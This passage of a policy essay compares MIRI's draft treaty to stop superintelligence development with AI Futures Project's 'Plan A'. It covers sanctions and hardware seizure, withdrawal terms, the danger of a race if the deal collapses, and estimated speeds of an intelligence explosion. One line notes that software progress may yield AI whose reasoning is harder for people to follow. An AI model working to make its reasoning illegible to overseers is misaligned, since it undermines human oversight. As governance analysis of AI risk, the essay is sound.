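MIRI proposes rewards for joining and pressure on countries that don't. Members would get supervised access to shared computing clusters, and poorer countries would get technical help and pay less towards monitoring. Outsiders could not buy advanced chips or the machines to make them, and members could ban imports of their AI services. Members would also forbid their citizens to fund, teach or assist banned research anywhere, and researchers who moved abroad to continue it would risk arrest. If an outsider still tried to build superintelligence, members could move from sanctions to cyberattacks and then to seizing or disabling its hardware.

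Most of this is deterrence by denial, and it would probably work well against most countries. A country with few chips and no way to make more would need many years of algorithmic progress to become dangerous. The United States and China would also be on the same side, as Washington and Moscow often were in enforcing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The countries outside the treaty that would be difficult to deal with are nuclear powers that could resist pressure and countries that already had many chips, which MIRI considers vital to bring in. MIRI concedes that if members were not sure they could stop an outside project, they might abandon the treaty and join the race.

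Under Article XV of the MIRI draft, a withdrawing member must help neutralise its own clusters during its 12-month notice period. Other states may still act against it after it leaves if it tries to build superintelligence. These terms are much stricter than the Non-Proliferation Treaty's, which let North Korea leave openly. But if the United States or China withdrew, the only other founding member would be its main rival, and a government that had decided to race would be unlikely to let that rival dismantle its data centres. The notice period would mainly help other states distinguish a government with a grievance, which might cooperate and could still change its mind, from one that was already breaking out.

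### When the deal itself has made a race more dangerous

If the treaty in the MIRI draft collapsed, roughly the chips that existed when it began would remain, minus those that had failed. Far more would remain if Plan A collapsed. Davidson compares the added chips to dry tinder that people stack inside a city while trying to keep out a fire. Under Plan A, companies would also have published training methods that regulators had banned them from using, and a defector could adopt these almost immediately. Knowing that its rival might reach superintelligence very quickly, each government might start first.

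The speed of such a race would depend on how much the extra chips help. AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* estimates that cutting research compute tenfold would make an intelligence explosion about six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to eight times. If adding compute speeds up an explosion at the same rate that cutting it slows one down, an explosion that would have taken a year before the deal would take the following lengths of time.

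| Growth in compute under the deal | 3.5 times faster per tenfold | 6 times faster | 8 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold (about 2033) | 30 days | 10 days | 6 days |
| 10,000-fold (about 2040) | 2.4 days | 7 hours | 2 hours |

The shortest times are hard to believe. A reader commenting on Davidson's post objects that some steps take a fixed time however many chips are available. If a tenth of the original year was waiting that more chips couldn't shorten, the explosion would take at least 36 days. That would give other states time to notice and perhaps to respond, although 36 days is only about as long as the quick response in the first table.

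Davidson would instead start by banning new data centres and chip factories while letting software improve slowly. If this deal collapsed, anyone who wanted to race ahead would first have to build more data centres, which takes a long time. Governments could also change course later, because it is easier to allow more chips than to persuade companies to scrap the ones they have. But new methods can leak to hidden projects, and progress through software may produce AI systems whose reasoning is harder for people to follow.

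Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative and says he would be happy with it, but he still sees advantages in Plan A's approach. Governments can destroy a data centre but not undo the discovery of an algorithm. Plentiful compute would also let developers adopt safer designs even if these needed ten times as many chips. AI Futures Project also suggests working out a version of Plan A that limits compute, which it says would be easier to enforce.

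Kokotajlo also considers what would happen if a new American president decided to build superintelligence and other countries left the data centres standing. He thinks the world would still be better off for the years of slower progress, and that the other countries would hold back only if they judged that things would probably go well. This underestimates how much their own losses from destroying the data centres could affect their decision. In the earlier example, a country that would lose 300 by destroying them, and that valued avoiding disaster at 1,000, would tolerate an increase of up to 30 percentage points in the chance of disaster before it acted.
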